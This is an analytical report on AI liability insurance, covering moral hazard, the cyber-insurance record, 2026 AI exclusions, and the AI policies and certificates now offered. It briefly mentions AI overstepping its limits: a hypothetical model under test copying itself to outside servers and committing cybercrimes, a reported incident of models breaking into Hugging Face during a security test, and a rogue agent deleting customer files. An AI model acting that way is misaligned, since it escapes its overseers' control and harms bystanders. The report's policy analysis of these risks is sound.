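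Frontier AI has few enough main developers for insurers to inspect them. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Inspecting three developers thoroughly would take less work than inspecting every tunnel or shipyard. But insurers that refused cover to all three would lose much of the business, so the developers can negotiate from a strong position.

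Insurers themselves are less concentrated, because many companies sell the ordinary policies that contain silent AI cover, without the specialist knowledge that tunnel insurers need. Reinsurers are therefore more likely to set a common position, as they did for tunnels. They do not yet appear to have the same motive, since no public figures show AI claims running at several times the premiums collected.

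A mutual like NEIL could avoid some of this difficulty. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recommends a specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally one they own jointly. He thinks a serious AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But he also describes developers as racing for market share, and expects such an insurer would probably not form without a carefully designed law. American power companies mostly served separate territories, so they had less to lose by showing one another how they worked.

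Two other conditions are weaker or missing for AI. Tunnel owners needed insurance to borrow money, but the largest AI developers may not need it. AI insurers also have no equivalent of the airworthiness certificate to ask for. The shipyard survey is probably the easiest model to copy, because it needs only a common set of questions and a developer willing to let the surveyor in.

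## Does insurance make firms safer, and what does the cyber record show?

Insurers lose money when their customers have accidents, so they have a reason to make those customers more careful. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because customers with less to lose tend to be less careful. A certification condition makes firms safer only if insurers prevent more accidents than moral hazard causes.

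In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can manage this, and sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. They point out that insurers collect detailed information about each customer and lose money when they misjudge one, while government inspectors often see only a small sample of what an industry does and earn nothing extra for being right. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a shorter version of the paper.

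Competition can also lead insurers to make firms safer. Suppose a sprinkler costs a baker £200 a year and cuts her expected fire losses by £500. An insurer that requires the sprinkler can lower her premium by £300. She is then £100 better off, the insurer keeps the other £200, and rivals that don't require sprinklers lose her business.

Ben-Shahar and Logue add that insurers can pay for precautions that protect other people. LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, deters car theft in general because thieves cannot tell which cars have it. A driver has little reason to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to her neighbours, but an insurer that covers many of them has more reason to do so. Insurers often took 20 percent off the premium for drivers who installed LoJack.

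Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that such hopes were too optimistic. In their view, most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance creates, so nobody is safer than they would be without insurance. They also think competition often discourages insurers from improving safety. As Trout summarises their argument, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because the customer is now a better risk.

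Trout's footnotes cite more studies that support the sceptics. One found strong evidence that car insurance increased moral hazard. Others found that insurers of company directors often fail to restrain misconduct, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mainly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits.

Both camps agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite good at it. The camps disagree about how often this happens and whether governments should rely on it.

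### Trout's framework

In December 2025 Trout proposed a way to predict when insurance makes an industry safer. His employer, AIUC, would benefit if policymakers accepted his conclusions, though he says that he completed the research before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

Trout starts with an imaginary world in which everyone is rational and well informed, and courts make firms pay for all the harm they cause. Firms there already take the right amount of care, so insurers cannot improve on it. He then looks for distortions, the features of a real industry that lead firms to take too little care. Distortions create the potential for insurance to help. Finally, he asks whether insurers will prevent enough harm to outweigh the moral hazard:

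net effect on safety = harm that insurers prevent − harm that moral hazard adds

Suppose a chemical company has $20 million in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of a spill that would do $100 million of damage. A $300,000 valve would halve that chance for a year, preventing $500,000 of expected damage. But the company can lose only its $20 million, so the valve would save it an average of just $100,000, and it doesn't buy the valve.

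Now suppose the law makes the company insure the full $100 million. Ignoring expenses, the premium is $1 million a year, or $500,000 with the valve. The valve now saves the company $500,000, so it buys one. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the valve works, and charges $1 million either way, the company again has no reason to buy it.

Insurance can also make a firm less safe. An uninsured company with $1 billion in assets would buy the valve because it would have to pay for the whole spill. If it bought full cover that cost the same with or without the valve, it would no longer save anything by installing it.

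The chemical company in this example is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it might do. Trout finds little sign of this problem among the largest AI developers, except perhaps in a very large catastrophe. He thinks their incentives are distorted mainly by the race for market share, overconfident founders, and rivals' ability to benefit from safety research they did not pay for.

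Trout sorts accidents by their size and by who suffers. The table gives his examples for frontier AI.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, costing over $100 million | A coding agent's bug shuts down a major technology platform | A model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes |

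He concludes that insurance could help most with rare harms to bystanders, in the bottom right of the table. Customers can stop buying a product that harms them, which gives its maker a reason to improve it even without insurance, but bystanders cannot do this. Firms also learn from mistakes that happen every week, but they may neglect rare disasters because people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero and a manager may leave long before one occurs.

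In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. CSIS notes that the platform had no contract with OpenAI at the time. The damage was far below $100 million, but the incident was otherwise fairly close to Trout's example of harm to non-customers.

### When insurers do enough

Insurance can improve safety but often fails to. Trout thinks whether it does depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market.

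Insurers can influence large companies most easily, because the premium from one big policy can pay for a proper inspection. They rarely make the same effort for consumers or small businesses. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

The kind of risk matters because insurers need to learn what prevents losses. This is hard when the technology or the law keeps changing, or when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos. When losses are small, insurers can sell cheap policies and learn from the claims. But a single catastrophe could ruin them before they learned anything, so those that knowingly cover catastrophes have to study the danger in advance, and many insurers prefer to exclude it.

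Another problem is that liability insurers can reduce claims without reducing harm. They may find it cheaper to hire good lawyers than to prevent accidents, especially if victims must prove that the company was negligent. Trout therefore favours clear and strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove fault.

Specialised insurers tend to prevent more losses than general ones, and mutuals do better than investor-owned insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which is investor-owned but covers only nuclear power, uses the results of its plant inspections to set premiums.

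It also has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so rivals cannot take the customers it has made safer. Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But he warns that a monopoly might prefer low safety standards where courts judge negligence by normal industry practice, since higher standards would make its customers easier to sue.

On this account, Lloyd's is not especially well suited to making AI firms safer. Its syndicates compete with one another and with outside insurers, and each holds only a share of a large policy. A syndicate that paid to study a developer's safety would therefore bear the whole cost but receive only part of the benefit. But Lloyd's has specialists, and its underwriters could share the cost of an independent assessment, as marine insurers did with the ship register.

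Studies of pollution insurance fit Trout's framework fairly well. Some found that insurance increased harm from frequent, minor pollution, and others found at best a small improvement. Insurance appears to have reduced harm from disasters such as oil spills and leaks from underground tanks. These studies covered different industries under different laws, so the size of the accidents may not explain the difference. Trout also doesn't try to measure the effects he describes, so two people could apply his framework to the same industry and reach opposite conclusions.

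### What governments hoped cyber insurers would do

Cyber insurance is the most useful recent test because it covers a fast-changing technology and has existed for more than two decades. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces its growth to a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when their personal data was stolen. Victims began to sue, and companies wanted cover for the legal bills. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

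In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims records to learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers also rewrote their policies every year, while a new regulation could take many years. Advocates of AI insurance now make much the same argument.

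The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen security. Most insurers priced cover by a company's revenue and industry, so a hospital that had spent heavily on security could pay the same premium as one of the same size that had not.

### Why insurers did not look more closely

Insurers mainly judged a company's security through a long questionnaire. It might ask whether the company encrypted its data, installed software updates regularly and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have an old account that needed only a password, which the insurer would learn about only after a thief had used it.

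Answers to yearly questions also go out of date. CSIS cites an estimate by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from over two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. If a company truthfully said in January that it updated its software every month, that answer may be nearly useless by June.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff blame competition for much of this. Brokers and customers wanted quick, easy assessments, and an insurer that insisted on testing a customer's network could lose the sale. Many insurers therefore kept using questionnaires even though better methods existed. CSIS, summarising the same research, says insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently.

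Insurers also learned less than they could have from their own claims. After a cyberattack on a customer, the insurer commonly supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. That lawyer may not want anyone to write down which defences were missing, because people suing the customer could use the document as evidence. This protects the customer in court but leaves both the customer and the insurer without a clear record of what went wrong.

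Insurance claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. The rise surprised insurers and showed how little they knew about cyber risk. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Past claims are a poor guide to future ones because attackers change their methods when defences improve.

### Ransom payments

Cyber insurance may have encouraged some attacks. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed the criminals behind the attacks they insured against. CSIS does not estimate how many additional attacks this caused.

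Suppose criminals demand a $500,000 ransom from a manufacturer that loses $1 million for every week its factory stays shut. If paying would reopen the factory two weeks sooner, the insurer would save $1.5 million on that claim. The money may help the criminals attack ten more companies, but an insurer with 5 percent of the market will probably cover at most one of them.

Kidnap insurance creates a similar problem, and Lloyd's has a better record there. Trout cites Anja Shortland's research on how insurers at Lloyd's govern ransoms as evidence that kidnap insurers have worked hard to avoid encouraging kidnappers. Few insurers sell this cover, so each has more to lose if ransoms rise. Cyber insurers are more numerous and harder to coordinate.

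### Do the required defences work?

Insurers might have improved security by refusing customers who lacked basic defences, even if they did not reward good security with lower prices. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. She offers no data for this, and companies had other reasons to adopt it, including pressure from regulators and software suppliers.

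Requiring a second proof of identity at login should, in principle, stop many break-ins, because a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. It probably protects a single account better than a whole company, which may have thousands of accounts and forget to protect one. Attackers can also get into a company through software flaws that don't require a login.

Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers often lack good evidence about which defences work best. Claims records do not always show which defences a victim had, and some companies may have overstated their defences when they applied for cover.

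Even complete records would not show how much insurers reduced break-ins by requiring multi-factor authentication. Suppose 2 percent of companies with it suffered a break-in each year, compared with 4 percent of those without it. The first group probably also trained its staff better and updated its software sooner, which might explain part of the difference. The comparison could also understate the benefit if companies adopt the defence because criminals often target them. Once most insurers refuse to cover companies without it, few such companies remain in the claims records for comparison.

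Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman that separates cause from selection in car insurance. It looked at American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, which is selection. But drivers also became about 30 percent safer once the monitoring began, which is much better evidence that the insurer changed their behaviour.

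There seems to be no equally clear result for cyber insurance. Researchers could look for one by studying an insurer that introduced a new requirement on a fixed date. Customers whose policies came up for renewal just after that date would have to comply almost a year before those who had renewed just before it. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a difference in the attacks they suffered over that year would show the effect of the requirement. The same method could test an AI certificate if insurers recorded incidents and shared the records with researchers.

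### Trout's reply

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly with the help of cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack. These changes answer the complaint about questionnaires well, but Trout does not report how many attacks they prevented.

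Trout also points to insurers' loss ratios, which are claims as a percentage of premiums. American cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 32.4 percent in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion worldwide. Ratios rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to normal. He concludes that insurers price the risk well overall.

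That explanation seems incomplete, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic. Trout also says that a ratio below 40 percent suggests insurers are charging too much, so 32.4 percent would suggest overcharging rather than accurate pricing.

A low loss ratio does not show that customers are safe. If claims double and an insurer doubles its premiums, the ratio stays the same. Insurers can also lower the ratio by excluding the worst attacks, and Trout acknowledges that exclusions account for some of their profits. Low ratios are consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's argument, because they accept that crude pricing may be enough to keep insurers solvent.

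Trout's better argument is that crude prices can still discourage risky growth. Suppose an insurer charges an AI company $10,000 for every million users, whatever its safeguards. Making the product safer wouldn't lower the company's premium, but releasing it more widely would raise it. If competition leads developers to release products too quickly, this charge gives them a reason to slow down. But it would have to be large enough to affect their decisions, and it would slow careful developers as much as reckless ones.

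He adds that insurers can demand safety without pricing it precisely. They can refuse customers who do not meet a standard, as most now do with multi-factor authentication. This supports the certification proposal, because an underwriter can check for a certificate without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. But somebody still has to know that the standard prevents losses, and cyber insurers often lacked good evidence that the defences they required worked.

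### What CSIS thinks was missing

CSIS agrees with much of Schwarcz and Wolff's account but is more hopeful about AI insurance. It argues that cyber insurers failed to improve security because they lacked shared incident data, standards that outsiders could audit, and tools to verify customers' defences. In its view, AI insurance could do better if governments and insurers built these at the start. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS research, promotes licensed verifiers and so has an interest in this explanation being accepted.

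The diagnosis is plausible but somewhat overstated. CSIS writes that cyber insurers never acquired tools for seeing inside their customers' security, but Trout describes continuous scanning with help from cloud companies. Trout also mentions two organisations that have begun to pool data on cyber losses. The CSIS report also says that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that insurers priced risk without improving behaviour.

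Even with better tools, insurers would still face pressure to test their customers lightly. Insurers could have hired experts to test customers' networks 15 years ago, but many chose not to because customers disliked the testing. A certificate might ease this problem, because a company could take one thorough test and show the result to every insurer. But companies might look for a less demanding certifier, as some shipowners did.

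CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to collect standardised data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to do it. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Trout also supports reporting and transparency rules, partly because they make it harder for companies to hide their failures.

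### What each side predicts for AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the pattern of cyber insurance, with crude premiums, brief assessments and exclusions for the largest losses. They say insurers might also require symbolic safeguards that look good in court but do little to prevent harm. They make an exception for risks that are easy to observe and count, such as crashes of self-driving cars. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports.

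Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that cyber insurance is an imperfect comparison. Criminals cause most cyber losses and change their methods to get around safeguards, whereas many AI losses will be accidents. In principle, that makes AI easier to insure, but Schwarcz and Wolff think the technology changes too quickly for insurers to benefit much. They add that AI losses fall under many kinds of policy, so insurers may build expertise more slowly than they did with separate cyber policies.

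A company's size may also become a worse guide to its risk. CSIS quotes William Altman of CyberCube, a firm that models cyber losses, as saying that ransomware used to require a paid team, which limited the number of targets worth attacking. If AI does the work almost for free, small companies become worth attacking too. An insurer that charged them little because criminals used to ignore them would have to examine their defences or raise premiums for all of them.

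Trout is more optimistic about testing, because an insurer can attack a copy of an AI system cheaply and repeatedly, whereas nobody can cause a reactor accident to see what happens. He also argues that insurers are good at judging the risk of catastrophes once they knowingly cover them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor operated, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had put it at one in 20,000.

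That is impressive, but it shows that insurers estimated the danger well, which is easier than reducing it. Insurers have also missed catastrophes they were not looking for, including the September 2001 attacks and pandemic business closures. They could easily miss a novel failure of a frontier model too.

Trout and his critics disagree little about everyday AI losses. He expects insurers competing to cover many small risks to make only modest efforts at prevention, and he thinks a broad, undemanding insurance requirement would do little good. He is optimistic mainly about insurers preventing catastrophic harm from a few large developers, and only if the government creates the right conditions, including compulsory cover. Without those conditions, he expects insurers to exclude catastrophic losses, leaving them no financial reason to prevent the accidents he thinks they could do most to prevent.

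## What do insurers exclude, cover and demand for AI products today?

American insurers spent much of 2026 getting permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Meanwhile, a smaller group, several of them at Lloyd's, began selling AI cover openly. Of six prominent sellers, only AIUC appears to require a safety certificate.

### The American exclusions

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when someone blames the business for an injury, damaged property or a wrong such as libel. Many insurers base these policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text,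 images, audio, video and code.

According to Verisk's summary of the three forms (Insurance Journal, 2026), the broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and copying someone's work in an advertisement. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. A printing firm with CG 40 48 on its policy would have no cover if an AI-written slogan libelled a rival, but would still have cover if an AI-designed sign fell on someone.

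W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. It excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, as well as claims over a company's own AI policies and procedures or its failure to notice that someone else's material came from an AI. Leung and colleagues compared insurers' public statements with a list of 55 AI threats and judged that Berkley's wording excluded 39 of them. Some insurers of architects and engineers now exclude AI-generated drawings, specifications and code.

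According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. An agent built on a language model probably counts as generative AI already, but a company could argue that its loss came from something the agent did, such as deleting a customer's files, rather than from content it created. A separate exclusion would settle that argument in the insurer's favour. Some policies may also leave agents out by accident. For example, a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

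### What a broad exclusion does to a claim

Suppose a furniture company uses a chatbot to draft the assembly instructions for a bookcase. An employee checks them but misses a wrong screw size, and the bookcase falls on a customer, who sues for $400,000. Under an ordinary policy, the insurer would hire the lawyers and pay the damages. Under the CG 40 47 exclusion, it can refuse to do either if the injury arose out of generative AI. The company will reply that the injury arose out of its employee's carelessness.

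American courts often read "arising out of" to require only a loose causal link, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that courts had not yet decided a leading case on how to interpret the AI exclusions. Until they do, the furniture company cannot be sure what its policy covers.

The word "alleged" in Berkley's exclusion matters because American liability insurers usually decide whether to defend a customer from the accusations in the lawsuit. If a client sues an accounting firm over a bad tax return and wrongly claims that the staff relied on AI, the firm might have to pay for its own defence.

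The client's lawyers have a reason to leave AI out of the lawsuit, because they would usually rather collect from an insurer than from a small firm. If many lawyers do this, court records and claims files will understate how often AI causes harm, and insurers will find the risk even harder to price.

A business may also lose cover because of software it did not choose. Presenters at an insurance agents' event noted that the filed definitions do not separate a company's own AI tools from services it buys, and they expected a "broad sweep" when claims arrive (Independent Agent, *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, also warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

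Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, defends them by arguing that an underwriter who could not exclude AI might refuse to insure a business at all. This argument is reasonable for a small manufacturer with one risky AI product, but less persuasive for a business that uses AI only to write emails.

### How many policies exclude AI

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

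Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that every state except Minnesota has at least one AI exclusion on file. State filings leave out policies whose wording insurers do not have to submit, including most of the direct insurance Lloyd's sells to American businesses.

None of these figures shows how many policies exclude AI. AIG obtained the option but has said it has no current plans to use it. Lam did not know in July how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms. McMullin expected some version of an AI exclusion to spread quickly to most kinds of policy, but said customers might object because nearly every business now uses AI. Most business policies run for a year, so an exclusion approved in the spring may not reach some customers until the following spring.

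CSIS reprints a table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that lists 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business insurance policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count probably exaggerates how far insurers have withdrawn cover because of AI, since some policies would not cover some of these risks anyway. For example, a policy for employment disputes would not pay for patent infringement with or without AI.

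Insurers can also limit what they pay for AI losses without excluding them. In April the Financial Times reported that QBE and Beazley were introducing lower caps for some AI-related losses within cyber policies, according to Assured (2026). These losses included regulatory fines for misusing AI and "LLMjacking", in which thieves use a company's AI system without permission. If a $10 million policy has a $500,000 cap on LLMjacking, a company that loses $2 million this way must pay $1.5 million itself.

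Rising litigation is one reason insurers are cautious. American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, which sells insurance against such suits. That figure is so high mostly because there were few lawsuits in 2021. The 137 percent growth in the final year is more informative, and still very fast.

### The AI cover on sale

Specialists now sell separate AI policies, while established insurers add wording to existing policies to confirm that those policies cover AI. CFC (2026), a London insurer, announced such wording in June for seven kinds of policy, including professional liability, intellectual property and cyber. The table compares CFC with five other sellers.

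| Seller | Who can buy | What triggers payment | Limit per customer | What the buyer must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Companies that sell or rely on a particular model | The model performs worse than an agreed level | Unclear | Evidence of the model's error rate, which Munich Re's experts examine |
| Armilla | Companies that build or use AI | AI errors, hallucinations, poor performance or breaches of regulations | $25 million | A model that passes Armilla's assessment |
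| Testudo | Medium and large businesses that use generative AI | A legal claim over the business's use of AI | Unclear | No access to internal systems needed |
| AIUC | Companies with AI agents | Harm caused by an agent's failure | $50 million | An AIUC-1 certificate and quarterly tests |
| CFC | Buyers of seven existing kinds of policy | The events those policies already cover, when AI is involved | That of the existing policy | No certificate or test announced |
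| Beazley | Buyers of its cyber and technology liability policies | The events those policies already cover, including attacks that use AI | That of the existing policy, with lower caps for some AI losses | Answers to questions about AI governance |

Munich Re's policy pays without a lawsuit. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in X-rays and guarantees hospitals that the software will miss no more than 5 percent of them. If the software misses 8 percent, the company owes the hospitals compensation, and Munich Re reimburses the company. Both sides can check the error rate, so they have less to argue about than in a negligence case.

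Armilla and Testudo sell policies on behalf of insurers, including Lloyd's syndicates. Chaucer and Axis Capital back Armilla, which began as an AI testing business. Testudo's policy is "claims-made", which means it covers claims brought while the policy is in force. If a law firm's chatbot gives bad advice in 2026 and the client sues in 2028, the firm needs a policy in 2028. This helps insurers of new technology, because they can raise prices or withdraw before most lawsuits over this year's models arrive.

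An insurer that confirms it covers AI may mean only a narrow kind of AI risk. On 17 September, Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology liability policies cover AI (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). According to *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026), the new wording deals with attackers who use AI, and brokers still need to check how the policies treat losses caused by the customer's own AI. A safety certificate would mostly concern the customer's own AI.

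A week later Beazley added two more options, for regulatory penalties and for voluntary shutdowns of AI systems (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). Shutdown cover could make customers safer if it pays for the income they lose. For example, a retailer whose pricing agent starts to malfunction on the busiest day of the year would have less reason to leave it running.

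CFC's wording extends beyond attackers' use of AI. In July, CFC (2026) said its media policy could still pay claims such as defamation or intellectual property infringement when AI had helped create the content. This is useful to publishers but gives them no new reason to check the AI's work.

A business with explicit AI cover may still have gaps in its insurance. Leung and colleagues give the example of criminals who use a fake video of an executive to trick staff into sending them money. A deepfake policy may pay for the investigation and response, but whether the stolen money is covered depends on the wording of a separate crime policy.

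Leung and colleagues also counted how many of their 55 threats each seller claims its product covers: 44 for AIUC, 30 for Armilla, 22 for Testudo and 12 for Munich Re. They treated a threat as covered if the seller's marketing named it, so these counts are upper limits. A policy with one clear, measurable trigger may be more dependable than one marketed as covering 44 threats.

### Certificates, tests and questionnaires

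Munich Re and Armilla do their own technical assessments instead of relying on a certificate. They need to know how often a particular model fails, and a general certificate might not include that. A company seeking quotes from both may therefore have to go through two assessments.

Beazley's questions about AI governance cost customers much less. But they rely on what a company says about its own safeguards, and cyber insurers learned that such answers can be incomplete or soon go out of date. CFC's June announcement mentions no new requirement for getting cover. CFC's chief underwriting officer, Nick Line, describes AI as "an accelerant of existing risk", which helps explain why the company might see no need for one.

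AIUC and Testudo disagree most clearly about what an insurer needs to know. AIUC wants to see how the product behaves, so an applicant must meet its standard and then undergo new tests every quarter. Testudo says it can quote a price the same day without connecting to the customer's systems. The data it collects on AI lawsuits can show which industries and uses of AI attract the most claims.

Suppose two hospitals of the same size use the same AI model to summarise patients' records. Doctors check every summary at one hospital but rarely do so at the other. Testing and an inspection of the hospitals' procedures could reveal this difference. An insurer relying on lawsuit data would probably put both hospitals in the same group and charge them similar prices, much as happened with crude pricing in cyber insurance.

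Testudo's approach still has advantages. A hospital that rents a model cannot open it for inspection, and the hospital's chance of being sued depends on its patients, its lawyers and its state's laws as well as on the software. Many businesses would also refuse to give an insurer access to confidential systems. AIUC emerged publicly in July 2025 and Testudo began underwriting in January 2026, so neither has sold AI cover long enough for its claims to show whose prices are more accurate.

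For now, Testudo weakens any certification condition, because a business that fails or declines AIUC's tests may be able to buy cover backed by Lloyd's from Testudo within a day. The two companies do not compete for every customer, since AIUC concentrates on agents and Testudo on businesses that use generative AI.

### Cover for frontier developers

None of the six products appears intended to cover a frontier developer's own liability. Testudo sells only to businesses that use generative AI. The other five can cover some companies that build AI products, mostly specialised tools or products that run on someone else's model. The largest developers arrange separate cover through brokers, as OpenAI has done.

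AXA XL, another large insurer, comes closer with an addition to its cyber policy, launched in October 2024. It covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models but excludes those that only use outside services such as ChatGPT. A frontier developer might qualify, but cover for poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act would address only some of its possible losses. CSIS points out that the policy leaves out the customers most likely to need help. Insurers can question a company much more easily about a model it controls than about one run by an outside provider.

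Businesses that pay to use AI models need insurance partly because they can recover little from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that pays $60,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a faulty answer could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. The main developers protect business customers against some intellectual property claims, but CSIS notes that this protection does not cover injuries, discrimination or defamation.

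The coverage limits available today would be enough for many ordinary losses. Air Canada had to pay a customer about 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave him wrong information. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used deepfakes of its executives. Either sum would fit within AIUC's $50 million limit, if the policy covered that kind of loss. That limit would cover less than half of a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and about 3 percent of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

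### Abraham and Sharkey's argument

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professors Abraham and Sharkey say they think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several kinds of liability policy already cover AI without mentioning it, and that explicit AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

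Abraham and Sharkey want courts to expect this growth and to consider each kind of harm separately. For example, a judge deciding whether a company should pay for injuries caused by its AI might worry that such claims are uninsurable. Abraham and Sharkey think the judge should ask whether insurers can cover injuries, and not be deterred by insurers' difficulty covering other claims, such as copyright.

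The market gives them a good deal of support. Some insurers that got permission to exclude AI have not done so, and CFC advertises AI cover as a reason to choose its policies. Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026. Insurers are also starting to see losses they can learn from. Gallagher's *AI liability not so silent* reports that a fifth of the insurance professionals in the broker's 2026 survey knew of customers with AI-related losses.

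Abraham and Sharkey first circulated their essay in November 2025, before the ISO exclusions took effect. Half of their argument depends on silent cover, which those exclusions target. Two of the exclusions, CG 40 47 and CG 35 08, remove cover even for injuries and property damage, which are among the easiest AI losses to insure.

Builders who lose cover for AI-assisted drawings may have no obvious place to buy a replacement. Insurance Business cites a report that found no separate AI policy for building contractors among insurers that file their forms with the states. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance.

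AI may also be harder to separate from other risks than hacking was. Bill Pieroni of the software company DXC said in Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* that insurers could "wall off" cyber risk. AI, however, can contribute to a wrong diagnosis, a biased hiring decision or a defective car part, and each of those claims falls under a different policy. That may slow the growth of a separate AI insurance market. It also makes exclusions harder to enforce, which could leave more silent cover in place than insurers intend.

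Leung and colleagues found that when insurers took a visible position on a threat, they claimed to cover it in 52.7 percent of cases and excluded it in 19.7 percent. The law firm Fenwick, however, describes exclusions as the more common response. Both could be right, because Leung and colleagues gave a start-up's policy with few customers the same weight as a standard form that any American insurer can adopt.

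Abraham and Sharkey's prediction seems fairly safe for a business with ordinary AI losses, at least over a decade or so. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and many companies could face gaps in coverage in the meantime. The prediction is much less convincing for frontier developers, whose possible losses already far exceed the coverage limits insurers offer.

If Abraham and Sharkey are right, a certification condition may become harder to impose, because customers will have plenty of insurers to choose from. Abraham has also argued, with Schwarcz, that insurers usually do little to make their customers safer. If both views are right, AI cover could become cheap and common while most insurers continue to sell it without asking for a certificate.

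## What would a safety certificate for a frontier model have to test?

Suppose a small software company sells an AI agent that handles airline refunds and runs on a frontier developer's model. An underwriter who asks for a safety certificate could receive one for the agent, the model or the developer. A certificate for the agent would help her estimate how often it pays the wrong passenger. One for the model might cover whether criminals could use it to attack a power grid, and one for the developer might cover how the company guards its models and supervises its experiments.

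She also needs to know which standard the assessor applied, what evidence they gathered and how much the company let them see. The certificate should have an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as a change of model. The table compares two existing certificates with the frontier AI audit that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. That audit would produce a report.

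| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Frontier AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Named AI agents | A company's system for managing AI | A frontier developer as a whole |
| Standard | 49 controls in six areas | Requirements for policies, risk assessments and reviews | The developer's own safety claims, the law and best practice |
| Evidence | Documents, code, logs and thousands of hostile prompts | Documents, records and interviews | Confidential records, staff interviews and tests |
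| Access | The agent and the software around it | Mostly records and staff | Deeper at each higher level |
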